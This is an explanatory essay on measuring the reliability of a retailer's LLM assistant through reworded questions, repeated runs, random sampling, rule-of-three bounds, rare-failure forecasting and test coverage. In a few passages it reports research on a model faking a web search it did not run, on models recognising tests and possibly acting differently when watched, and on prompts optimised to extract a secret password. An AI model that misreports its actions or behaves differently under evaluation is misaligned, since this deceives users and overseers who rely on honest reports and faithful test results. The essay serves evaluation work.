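In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) combined reworded questions with more careful grading than in earlier work. They tested about 20 models on each of six benchmarks, with a median of seven to ten wordings per question. On the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, where a program checked whether answers were mathematically equivalent, the median model got about 20% of questions right in some wordings and wrong in others. On MMLU the figure was 37%. The models' ranking by average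 accuracy nevertheless stayed almost the same, as Hua and colleagues would have predicted.

Two models can have almost the same average and still differ in how dependable they are. Faghih and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B scored within 0.1 points of each other on MMLU when results were averaged over wordings. With five wordings of a question, Llama 3 was 10.0 points more likely to get all five right, while Llama 3.1 was 9.3 points more likely to get at least one right. Llama 3 would suit the retailer better, because a customer who gets a wrong answer about returns may not know to ask again.

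### Twenty chances to fail

Suppose an assistant answers every original question correctly, but each of 20 rewordings of each question independently has a 3% chance of a wrong answer. Then 46% of questions show at least one failure (1 − 0.97^20), so worst-case accuracy is 54%, even though the assistant fails only three customers in 100.

The same calculation makes the 27% from the students' grading less alarming. If each of the 12 templates independently had about a 2.6% chance of changing the result, roughly 27% of questions would show a change.

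It explains less of the BenchDrift result. Thakur and colleagues found a flip in 67.2% of problems, which a flip rate of about 5.4% per rewording would produce over 20 independent rewordings. But a single randomly chosen rewording caused a flip in 30% of those problems, or about 20% of all problems (0.30 × 67.2%). At that rate, 20 independent rewordings would have caused a flip in nearly 99% of problems. The actual figure was only 67.2%, so the flips must be concentrated in certain problems, while others don't flip under any rewording.

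The number of rewordings accounts for much of the gap between average and worst-case accuracy. It doesn't account for a flip rate of one in five from a single rewording. It also doesn't account for the three to six points that models lost on GSM8K when Faghih and colleagues averaged over wordings in their earlier study, because adding rewordings doesn't systematically lower an average.

### Running the same input twice

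Thakur and colleagues ran each wording only once and wrote that temperature 0 removes sampling noise. But replies can still vary at that setting. In a September 2025 experiment, Thinking Machines Lab used it to send a model the same prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different replies. The cause is the rounding described earlier, which depends on the order of operations. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20 gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

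After Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 replies were identical. LMSYS reports that its version of this fix slows the server by about 34% on average, compared with 61.5% in the original post. A retailer that rents access to a model usually can't change the server's calculations, so it has to measure the variation instead.

Most differences between replies don't affect whether the answer is right. Faghih and colleagues reran four models on 6,596 wordings of GSM8K questions at temperature 0, and 1.2% to 2.3% of results flipped between right and wrong, about equally in both directions. Even these few flips could inflate a worst-case figure. If 2.2% of results flipped independently on each rerun, 20 reruns of the *same* wording would produce at least one flip for 36% of questions. The true figure would probably be lower, because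 the same borderline questions are likely to flip repeatedly.

To separate the effect of rewording from random variation between runs, Faghih and colleagues gave four models seven wordings of each question and ran every wording five times at temperature 0.7. They compared how often two answers to the same question differed in correctness when the wording was the same and when it was different. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3-8B's answers differed in correctness 6.6% of the time with the same wording and 17.2% of the time with different wordings. Different wordings produced significantly more disagreement in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In the remaining combination, the model got only about 1% of questions right, so two answers could rarely differ in correctness.

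The chance of getting all five answers right was also 0.5 to 11.3 points lower with five different wordings than with five runs of one wording. Developers who test an item by running it five times will therefore tend to overestimate how reliably the application answers it when customers use their own words.

The effect also appears in systems that retrieve documents, like the retailer's assistant. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) repeated its whole evaluation three times with two models. In every run, accuracy fell on questions that people had rewritten, and the drop was large compared with the differences between runs.

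Variation between runs can be much larger when a system takes actions. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026) tested agents that carry out tasks on websites, at temperature 0 and with a fixed random seed. In the main setup, repeating the same test changed the outcome of 12.1% to 14.3% of tasks. Some of that came from changes in the websites. A customer-service assistant that looks up live orders would have the same problem. If a study of such an assistant found that 13% of outcomes changed when requests were reworded, it would have no evidence of a wording effect unless it had also repeated the original requests.

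### Rewordings that change the question

A flipped answer isn't evidence of instability if the new wording has a different right answer. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) describe making this mistake in the first version of their benchmark, which tests whether model judges give the same verdict when the judging instructions are reworded. One template reversed the meaning of the answers, so a perfectly consistent judge looked unstable. They withdrew that version after reviewers found serious faults.

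Smaller shifts in meaning are harder to spot. *When Stability Fails* (2026) had models select genes from the same experimental data. Each prompt gave very similar results from run to run, so random variation can't explain why two prompts with nearly the same meaning gave different selections. However, the paper acknowledges that the prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so the models may have responded correctly to a real difference.

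If 2% of rewordings changed the meaning, about 33% of problems with 20 rewordings each would have at least one that did (1 − 0.98^20). Thakur and colleagues call the lack of human checks the most important open question about their exact figures. They also warn that a judge that is stricter or more lenient with reworded problems than with originals would distort the balance between gains and losses.

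Faghih and colleagues used a stricter procedure. One model wrote the rewordings, and a program discarded any that shared more than 80% of their words with the original. Two other models had to agree that the versions were interchangeable, and a fourth, smaller model checked that each version implied the other. Five people reviewed 1,072 pairs and agreed with the outcome for 97–98% of them. The other 2–3% could explain some flips, but hardly the gap between 6.6% and 17.2% on TruthfulQA.

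*When Protection Overrides Consequences*, which reports the clearest null result, on 262 decision problems, also checked meanings carefully. Two judges checked each paraphrase for meaning, constraints, natural English and a real change of wording. The researchers read 50 of the paraphrases and found no changes in meaning. Four models answered every version four times. The study measured how often the models attended first to a person or animal at little risk, such as a dog in a raincoat, and left an object, such as a watercolour painting, to be damaged.

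The estimates behind the finding of no reliable change are imprecise for some models. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the 95% confidence interval for the change in this rate runs from −6.3 to +0.3 percentage points. For Jev 1.13, a model that outputs structured decisions, it runs from −22.3 to +9.8 points, so a large shift could have gone undetected. The paraphrases also had to keep the two options in their original order and add nothing new, which makes them milder than many of BenchDrift's rewordings.

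### Checks for a rewording study

**Repeated runs.** A study should run the original wording more than once and compare the disagreement between runs with the disagreement between wordings. Bellibatlu and colleagues give each judge the same item four times, twice under one instruction and twice under a reworded one, and calculate:

Effect of rewording = agreement between the two wordings − agreement between two runs of the same wording

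When Claude Haiku rated the coherence of summaries on a scale from 1 to 5, it gave the same rating in 99.8% of repeated runs and 79.2% of reworded ones, a drop of 20.6 percentage points. Random variation explains almost none of the disagreement between wordings.

The subtraction can mislead when a model's ratings are very inconsistent even without rewording. DeepSeek V4 Flash's ratings matched in only 67.0% of repeated runs on the same task, and in 61.6% when the wording changed. Its effect of −5.4 points looks much better than Haiku's, but its ratings were less repeatable than Haiku's in both cases. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret results from judges whose repeated ratings match less than 90% of the time.

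People should read at least a sample of the rewordings, including those that caused flips, to check that the meaning hasn't changed. For the retailer, someone who knows the returns policy should do this, because a small change such as "damaged" to "faulty" could make a different rule apply.

Replacing a rigid grader with a model judge removes one source of false flips but may add another, the wording of the judge's instructions. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 judges with pairs of instructions such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?". After they subtracted the variation between runs, rewording the instruction lowered agreement by an average of 5.7 points on factual questions and 18.1 points on summary ratings. Agreement fell by 3.4 and 4.5 points when judges chose the better of two texts. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also found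 low consistency between reworded judging prompts, but people rated the prompts' equivalence at only 76 out of 100, so some of the disagreement may reflect differences in meaning.

This doesn't overturn the comparison by Hua and colleagues, who used the same judging instructions for all 12 templates. Their judge's task was also easier because it was given the correct answer. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, its agreement with the students was 0.92 overall but only 0.67 on NarrativeQA, which asks for short free-form answers about stories. The students agreed with one another about as poorly on that benchmark. The retailer should therefore compare its grader's verdicts with human ones on its own kind of answers, in both original and reworded versions.

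These checks require more runs, but there are ways to limit how many. Faghih and colleagues found that testing two wordings of half the questions, which takes as many runs as testing every question once, gave good estimates on benchmarks with 600 or more questions. It worked much less well on a benchmark with 106. The retailer has only 200 items, so it would do better to keep them all and run each one twice in its original wording and twice in a reworded version, for 800 runs in total.

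## What a sample of inputs can say about all inputs

The retailer would learn a good deal about its 200 items by running them repeatedly and in several wordings. How far the results apply to the 50,000 requests that arrive each day depends on how the developers chose those items.

### Four ways to choose test items

Most golden datasets are hand-picked, so their pass rates describe only the items in them. Estimating the failure rate in traffic from a sample requires knowing how likely each request was to be included, and nobody knows that for requests a developer happened to think of. If the developer tends to think of questions that the assistant handles well, all 200 items could pass while the assistant fails on 1% of traffic, or on 40%. Adding items chosen the same way makes the pass rate for that kind of item more precise but doesn't remove the bias. Hand-picked items therefore put no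 statistical limit on the failure rate in traffic, although any failures they reveal are real.

Suppose the developers instead draw 200 requests at random from last week's logs, and the assistant fails on six. Every request had the same chance of selection, so the failure rate in the sample is a fair estimate of the rate in last week's traffic. The estimate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1% to 6.4%. That interval corresponds to between 550 and 3,200 bad answers a day. The developers could not calculate such a range from six failures in a hand-picked set, because those requests were not chosen at random.

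The developers can also divide requests into groups, called strata, and draw at random within each group, or draw more heavily from requests where a bad answer would do the most harm. Both designs change the mix of requests, so the developers have to reweight the results to match the mix in traffic. In the table, p(x) is again request x's share of traffic, and q(x) is the probability that the developers draw x.

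| Design | How developers choose items | Estimated failure rate in traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked | By judgement | None |
| Random | Every logged request has the same chance | Failures / number of items |
| Stratified | At random within each group | Sum over groups of (group's share of traffic × failure rate of its items) |
| Weighted by harm | With a higher q(x) where a failure would do more damage | Average over all items, counting p(x)/q(x) for a failure and 0 for a pass |

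### Matching the mix of requests

Software engineers worked on this problem long before language models. In 1993 the reliability engineer John Musa proposed that testers start from an operational profile, which StickyMinds' *more reliable software faster and cheaper* defines as a complete set of a system's operations with their probabilities. An operation is a major task, such as processing a fax call. In a set of slides, Musa (1999) gives part of the profile of a telephone service called Fone Follower. Answered voice calls with no pager have a probability of 0.18, unanswered voice calls with no pager 0.17, and fax calls 0.15. A tester running 200 tests would assign 36, 34 and 30 of them to these operations.

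The designers of a telephone service know its operations in advance, but the retailer has to invent its categories and label a sample of logged requests to find out how common each one is. The resulting profile determines only how many questions about returns the dataset should contain. Customers can ask about returns in thousands of ways, so the developers still need to draw questions at random within that category.

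Knowing the real mix also lets developers correct an existing score. Suppose an assistant passes 98% of simple questions and 70% of complex ones. On a golden dataset in which 60% of the items are simple, it scores:

0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 70% = 86.8%

If only 20% of the questions in traffic are simple, customers get:

0.2 × 98% + 0.8 × 70% = 75.6%

At 50,000 requests a day, that is 12,200 bad answers instead of the 6,600 implied by the score. The developers can correct the score without new tests by multiplying each group's pass rate by the group's share of the logs and adding the results, which gives the stratified estimate.

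Reweighting corrects only the balance between groups. If the developers wrote the complex questions themselves and made them easier than real ones, both the 70% and the corrected total will be wrong. The corrected total is also less precise than you would expect from 200 items, because only 80 of them are complex, while complex questions make up 80% of traffic. Even if the items in each group were drawn at random, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points. With 160 complex items and 40 simple ones, it would be about 6.

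Drawing by harm works in a similar way. Suppose 1% of requests concern products that could injure someone, such as a heater under recall. A random sample of 200 would contain about two of these requests. The developers decide to draw 100 of them and 100 others, and find ten failures in the first group and three in the second. The raw failure rate is 6.5%. But hazard requests are 1% of traffic and half of the sample, so each one counts for 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each ordinary request counts for 0.99/0.5 = 1.98:

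(10 × 0.02 + 3 × 1.98) / 200 ≈ 3.1%

The developers also learn that the assistant mishandles about 10% of hazard requests, or 50 a day. They could hardly have learned this from a sample with two such requests. But the overall estimate becomes less certain, because it depends almost entirely on three failures among 100 ordinary requests. To estimate harm instead of the number of failures, they would also weight each failure by how much harm it does. Statisticians call the general technique importance sampling.

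### Random draws from real logs

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared random and selected prompts on ChatGPT. They took random conversations from an existing model's logs, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. A grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. After the new model's release, the researchers ran the same grader on real traffic to check their predictions.

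The comparison set was OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which are real user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Where the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the random sample correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. The challenging prompts did so only 54% of the time, barely better than chance, because people had selected them for difficulty and they no longer represented traffic.

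Random sampling did less well against a simple forecast that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the random sample came closer than the forecast in 11 of 20 categories but was no better on average. It was more accurate mainly where rates changed a lot.

Williams and colleagues made their largest error in predicting "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They blame most of their large errors on differences between the test environment and the live one, and calculate that without those differences the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A retailer could make the same kind of mistake by replaying real requests against an assistant that uses an outdated copy of the order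 database.

A random sample also represents only the population it came from. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The predictions were within a factor of about three on average, which is surprisingly good for such old conversations. But WildChat contains few conversations involving agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with tools, and in six categories connected with agents the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others.

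Models can also sometimes recognize hand-written tests. Williams and colleagues had a model judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. It labeled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from conventional evaluations as tests, along with 5.4% of real conversations. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its score will be misleading even when the test covers the right subjects. But the conventional evaluations included exam questions and coding tasks with obvious formatting, so a plain question about a damaged kettle would probably be harder to recognize as a test.

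### What 200 passes can rule out

Suppose the retailer draws 200 random requests and the assistant handles all of them well. The observed failure rate is 0%, but the true rate could be higher, and the developers can calculate how much higher.

If the true failure rate is F, one random request passes with probability 1 − F, and n independent requests all pass with probability (1 − F)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of F at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

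(1 − F)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − F) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

F ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − F) is very close to −F when F is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For 200 requests it gives 1.5%, so the retailer could still be giving about 750 customers a day a bad answer. The rate could be higher, but then the assistant would answer all 200 requests correctly less than one time in 20.

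| Random requests, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate | Bad answers per day, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 7,000 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 2,900 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 750 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 150 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 |

The usual textbook formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, doesn't work when a test finds no failures, because the calculated standard error is then zero. The formula would put the failure rate at exactly 0%, with no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such formulas for any test with fewer than a few hundred items.

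To show that fewer than one request in 10,000 fails, the retailer would need about 30,000 passes and no failures. Grading those answers at one a minute would take a person 500 hours. Even samples as large as OpenAI's can miss rare failures. Sheahan and Carroll tested about 100,000 conversations per model, and note that a sample of that size has a 95% chance of containing a behaviour only if it occurs at a rate of at least roughly 0.003%. Williams and colleagues mention a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A sample of a million would miss it about 90% of the time.

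One failure among the 200 raises the upper bound from 1.5% to about 2.35%. After fixing that failure, the developers need a fresh sample with no failures to get back to 1.5%.

If a grader misses half of all failures at random, 200 recorded passes only show that the rate of failures it catches is below 1.5%, so the bound on the actual failure rate doubles to 3%.

### Why ten variants don't count as ten items

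Developers often enlarge a dataset by writing several versions of each question, or by having a language model write them. Suppose the retailer has 20 questions with ten versions each, for a total of 200 items. If the assistant gets one version of a question right, it will probably get the other nine right too, so each additional version provides less information than a new question would.

How much less depends on the correlation ρ between the results for two variants of the same question. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. With m variants per question, the variance of the average score is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as it would be for independent items. Dividing the number of items by this factor gives the effective sample size. If ρ is 0.6:

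200 / (1 + 9 × 0.6) = 200 / 6.4 ≈ 31

The 200 items give about as much information as 31 independent ones. If they all pass, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 9%, or 4,600 bad answers a day. For 200 independent items, it would be 1.5%, or 750 a day. The 9% figure is approximate because the formula describes the uncertainty of an average, not of a run with no failures. But the bound can't exceed 13.9%, the figure for 20 independent questions.

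A correlation of 0.6 is realistic because it roughly matches the share of variance that Romanou and colleagues found between questions. That share was about half in most open-weight models and larger, but below 75%, in the two commercial ones. The 200 items give as much information as 36 independent items if the correlation is 0.5, and as much as 26 if it is 0.75.

To estimate the failure rate, the retailer should therefore use 200 runs to test 200 different questions. Testing ten variants of one question is useful for finding out whether the answer flips, but not for estimating that rate. Picking 20 conversations at random and testing ten messages from each loses information in the same way. Economists have long debated when clusters like these call for wider error bars, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) draws on their work.

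### Estimating what the sample has missed

A random sample of requests contains some information about the kinds of request it lacks. According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, while breaking German naval ciphers in the Second World War, Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good found a way to estimate the probability of an event that had never occurred. Their estimate is the share of the sample made up of things that occur exactly once.

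Suppose the retailer labels 10,000 logged requests by topic, and 300 topics appear only once. The Good–Turing method estimates that 300/10,000 = 3% of requests, or about 1,500 a day, would concern topics missing from the sample. If we remove one request from the sample, its topic is missing from the other 9,999 only if that topic appeared once, which is true for 3% of the requests. The next customer's request should concern a new topic about as often.

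*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee for this estimate when the draws are independent. With 10,000 requests, the estimate is within about five percentage points of the true value with 95% probability. With 200 requests, the margin grows to 36 points, which is too wide to be useful. These are worst-case figures, and typical errors are smaller. Even so, a sample the size of a golden dataset is too small for making this estimate.

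The estimate has had its most direct use in fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer runs software on millions of partly random inputs and watches for crashes. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares this to an ecologist collecting insects in a rainforest. Each input is an insect, and its species is the path it takes through the program's code, together with whether it causes a crash. Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on a widely used image-processing library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had found no crashes, and 447 paths had occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore 447 / 63.6 million, or about 7 in a million. Twelve hours later, it had fallen to about 0.8 in a million.

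A crash would count as a new species, so the chance that the next input causes one can't be higher than the chance that it reveals a new species. A run that found no crashes therefore still gives an upper bound on the risk, but only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, point out that a fuzzer that learns from earlier inputs gets better at finding a given error over time, so its inputs are not independent draws. They propose estimators that allow for this. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) addresses the opposite error, in which the usual calculation overstates the remaining risk because it treats parts of a program as independent when one part often runs only if another does.

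The retailer can use the estimate but not the bound on failures. A language model has no separate code paths to count, so the developers have to define the species themselves, for example as topics. The 3% is then the chance that the next request has a new topic. It doesn't bound the chance that the request fails, because an answer can also be wrong on a topic that the sample contains many times.

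This decomposition shows how much requests on new topics could affect the overall success rate. If 3% of requests are on new topics and 97% of the rest get an acceptable answer, the overall rate is 94.1% if every request on a new topic fails and 97.1% if every one succeeds. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) uses the same decomposition for devices that recognize a wearer's activity from motion sensors.

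Pal and colleagues' results also show that such estimates depend strongly on the chosen categories. A public dataset of 14 activities yielded 44 categories when they also distinguished the tilt of the sensor, and 78 when they added the intensity of movement. With a still finer division, about 95% of the data fell into categories with fewer than five examples. For the retailer, the estimated unseen share would be zero if the categories were "orders", "returns" and "other", but close to 100% if every distinct sentence were its own category. A topic list is useful only if the assistant handles requests within a topic similarly, and the research on rewording gives reason to doubt that it does.

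### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

A single pass-or-fail test rarely distinguishes an assistant that gives a dangerous answer to a question once in 50 attempts from one that does so once in a billion, because both will usually pass. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several models. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its most probable answer to each request, it complied with 1.6% of them. Over 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

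Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these hidden differences to predict failures that no test has yet produced. Their method, developed mainly at Anthropic, has four steps:

1. For each test query, estimate the probability p that the model's output shows the unwanted behaviour. They call this the elicitation probability.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
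3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that reach it. The third-highest of 900 scores, for instance, stands for a level that roughly three queries in 900 reach.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten points and extend it to rarer queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from shorter records. For many kinds of data, the highest values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues argue that these scores should follow the Gumbel pattern, which looks like a straight line on such a plot.

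Suppose the most dangerous 1% of queries have an elicitation probability p of at least 0.01%, and the most dangerous 0.1% have at least 0.1%. Then −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. On a straight line, it falls by another quarter with every further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The forecast probability is therefore about 0.6% for the worst query in 10,000 and about 2% for the worst in 100,000.

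Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each substance, then made forecasts from small subsets and checked them against much larger ones. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases.

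Across test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value, and the average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. Many of those misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average error was under two percentage points. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

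Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence, such as a statement that mixing bleach and vinegar makes chlorine gas. A developer with access to the model's probabilities can calculate that in a single pass. Estimating the probability of *any* harmful answer takes repeated sampling, and in a smaller experiment Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers per query. At 100 answers per query, the retailer would have to grade 90,000 answers for 900 queries, as many as if it tested 90,000 requests once each. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping the sampling early for queries that are clearly not among the most dangerous.

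The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption but did not study what happens when the two distributions differ. The assumption fails when a golden dataset is hand-picked or when traffic changes over time.

### How the forecasts have held up

Several groups have since worked on the first step, estimating each query's probability. Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to the model's answers. They alter the model's internal calculations so that harmful answers become common, sample from the altered model, and reweight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition, but it requires access to the model's weights, which most companies that rent a model don't have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*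 (2026) offers another estimator and suggests that more accurate probabilities could improve Jones and colleagues' forecasts.

Angell and colleagues also report accurate predictions for unseen queries, but their test was easy. They took 309 questions with 25 paraphrases each, and put a random 30% of the paraphrases in the test set and the rest in the simulated deployment, so every question almost certainly had paraphrases in both sets. The result shows that the method can predict risk for new wordings of familiar questions, but it is much weaker evidence that the method works for new questions.

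The forecasting method did badly on a harder test. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to real user prompts from WildChat labeled "toxic" and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one case, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60.

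They divide the forecast's error into parts. One is random noise from having only a few top scores, which tends to make the forecast slightly too high. Another comes from the true curve bending away from the straight line. The most serious for a developer occurs when deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. In one of their experiments, a model had instructions never to reveal a password, and 0.32% of the prompts were strings that a program had optimized to extract it. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these strings, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test set contains none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts, and fitting it more carefully won't correct the error.

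The forecast could fail in that experiment even though both sets of prompts came from the same distribution, as Jones and colleagues assume. Jones and colleagues' own queries may have suited the method unusually well, because a single model wrote all the queries about a substance from the same instruction. The retailer's traffic is probably more like WildChat, with many unrelated kinds of request, some of which appear once a month. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its worst failures become easier to forecast, which greatly reduced the error in their experiments with small models.

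Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, avoid extrapolation by approaching a rare failure in stages. For example, they find the worst tenth of a batch of prompts, generate more prompts like those, and find the worst tenth again. They then multiply the fractions, so three stages reach an event with a probability of one in 1,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long outputs. But the method needs a distribution of prompts that it can sample from, and theirs comes from a mathematical rule that turns random numbers into strings of tokens. They warn that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. To estimate that, the retailer would need to apply the method to prompts that its customers send.

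## Ways to measure coverage of topics, documents and model activity

Coverage is the fraction of a chosen list that a dataset covers, so it depends on the list, just as the Good–Turing estimate of unseen requests depends on how developers divide requests into topics. The retailer's 200 items could cover 90% of a list of topics but only 55% of the policy chunks, and neither figure would give the share of customers' questions that the items represent.

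### Why code coverage says little about a language model

Code coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that run at least once during the tests. If the retailer's refund code has 40 lines and the tests run 36 of them, line coverage is 90%, and the developers can see which four lines to test next. The denominator comes directly from the program, so developers don't have to make up a list of what to cover.

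Even for an ordinary program, code coverage can't count lines that the programmer forgot to write. In *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (2026) give the example of a function that should average the whole numbers from n to m, and return −1 if n is larger than m. If the programmer leaves out the check, one test with ordinary numbers still runs every line and gives 100% coverage. Adding a test with n = 7 and m = 5 would expose the fault but wouldn't raise the score.

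Code coverage is even less useful for a neural network, because the same few lines of arithmetic run for every input. *DeepXplore* (2017), by Pei and colleagues, introduced an alternative called neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a set of inputs activates. In the paper's tests, ten randomly chosen inputs ran 100% of the Python code of every network but never activated more than 34% of a network's neurons. In the networks that recognized photographs, ten inputs activated at most 1.5%.

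Ma and colleagues describe the input space of generative AI applications as open and unbounded, because people write with typos, in dialect, in anger and with unstated assumptions. Since there is no complete list of inputs to measure coverage against, researchers have looked for other things to count, such as topics, documents or the model's internal activity.

### Lists of topics and user types

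The simplest measure starts with a list that the developers write themselves:

Topic coverage = topics with at least one test item / topics on the list

Suppose the retailer's developers list 40 topics and the 200 items cover 36 of them, so coverage is 90%. They write items for the other four topics and reach 100%. Later, they label a sample of logged requests and find 50 topics, including ten that nobody had listed, such as trade-ins and repairs after the warranty ends. Measured against all 50, coverage was 72% before the extra work and 80% after it. The 100% was correct for the developers' list, but it could not show that topics were missing because it was calculated only from that list.

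A list of user types has the same weakness. The developers might think of new customers and business customers but forget people who received a product as a gift and have no order number. The measure also counts a topic with one easy item the same as a topic with 20 varied ones.

Test sets can leave gaps even when the list of categories to cover is short. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) describes a user study in which participants built test sets for a prompt, using either the paper's proposed workflow or a baseline. Test sets built with the proposed workflow had 58% coverage of four categories, such as the target group, which was significantly more than with the baseline. Participants also marked 51.9% of the test inputs as failures at least once, compared with 26.7% with the baseline. But the proposed workflow also produced about twice as many inputs (179 against 86), which could account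 for some of the extra coverage. The study also does not separate the effect of coverage on failures from the workflow's other effects.

A written specification can supply the list instead. Tambon and colleagues use the requirements in a prompt that asks a model to write a program. Their method works out which tests go with which requirements:

1. A program splits the prompt into separate requirements.
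2. A language model reads the prompt and a test, and the program measures how surprised the model is by the test, meaning how low a probability the model assigns to the test fitting the prompt.
3. The program artificially increases the model's attention to one requirement and measures the surprise again.
4. If the surprise falls by more than a set amount, the test counts as covering that requirement.

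Prompt coverage is the number of covered requirements divided by the total. If the retailer's standing instructions contained 12 requirements and the items covered nine, prompt coverage would be 75%. However, Tambon and colleagues developed the measure for generated programs, and a customer can ask about many things that the retailer's instructions don't mention.

Another option is to extract the topics from the documents. In *Coverage, Not Averages*, Klearman, Revutchi and colleagues (2026) have a language model identify the subjects each document discusses. They convert the subjects into embeddings, link each one to its nearest neighbours, and use an algorithm to find groups with many links. Each group becomes a topic.

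They applied this to NFCorpus, a benchmark for search systems with about 3,600 medical documents and 323 test queries. The queries covered only 51% of the topics. One group of 26 topics accounted for 17.3% of the documents but 1.1% of the queries, and the immune cells topic had 122 documents and one query. Search systems also did worse on the topics with few queries, so the average score hid some of their weaknesses. After a language model wrote queries for the neglected topics, a test set of similar size covered 90% of the topics.

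What a developer chooses to count can even change which product they buy. Klearman and colleagues compared two commercial embedding models on 1,000 resampled versions of the test set. OpenAI's model won 32.2% of the comparisons when every query counted equally, and 63.3% when every topic did. The right weighting depends on the goal. The retailer would weight each topic by its share of traffic to estimate how many customers get a bad answer, and weight topics equally to find weak ones.

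Because this list comes from the documents, it still omits anything they don't discuss. If customers often ask whether the retailer matches competitors' prices but no policy mentions it, the list won't include that topic. Users' wording can also differ from the wording in the documents. In NFCorpus, queries about health misinformation, such as "Raw Food Diet Myths", use everyday language while the relevant documents use scientific terms, and search systems scored poorly on these queries.

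### Distance between questions and documents

Embeddings can measure how well a topic is covered, not only whether it is covered. Broestl, Struever and colleagues (2025) use them in *Methodological Framework for Quantifying Semantic Test Coverage in RAG Systems* to measure how close the test questions come to each part of the documents. RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) systems retrieve documents before they answer, as the retailer's assistant does.

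A single embedding model converts the document chunks and test questions into embeddings, and a program removes questions that look like outliers. The program then finds the cosine distance from each chunk to the nearest remaining question. This distance is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

Basic coverage = 1 − average distance from a chunk to its nearest question

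For a second score, weighted coverage, an algorithm sorts the chunks into clusters. The program multiplies the basic coverage within each cluster by the cluster's share of the chunks and adds up the results.

Suppose the retailer's 100 chunks fall into three clusters:

| Cluster | Chunks | Average distance to nearest question | Cluster score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders and delivery | 60 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
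| Returns | 30 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Product safety | 10 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The two scores are:

Basic: 1 − (60 × 0.2 + 30 × 0.3 + 10 × 0.6) / 100 = 0.73

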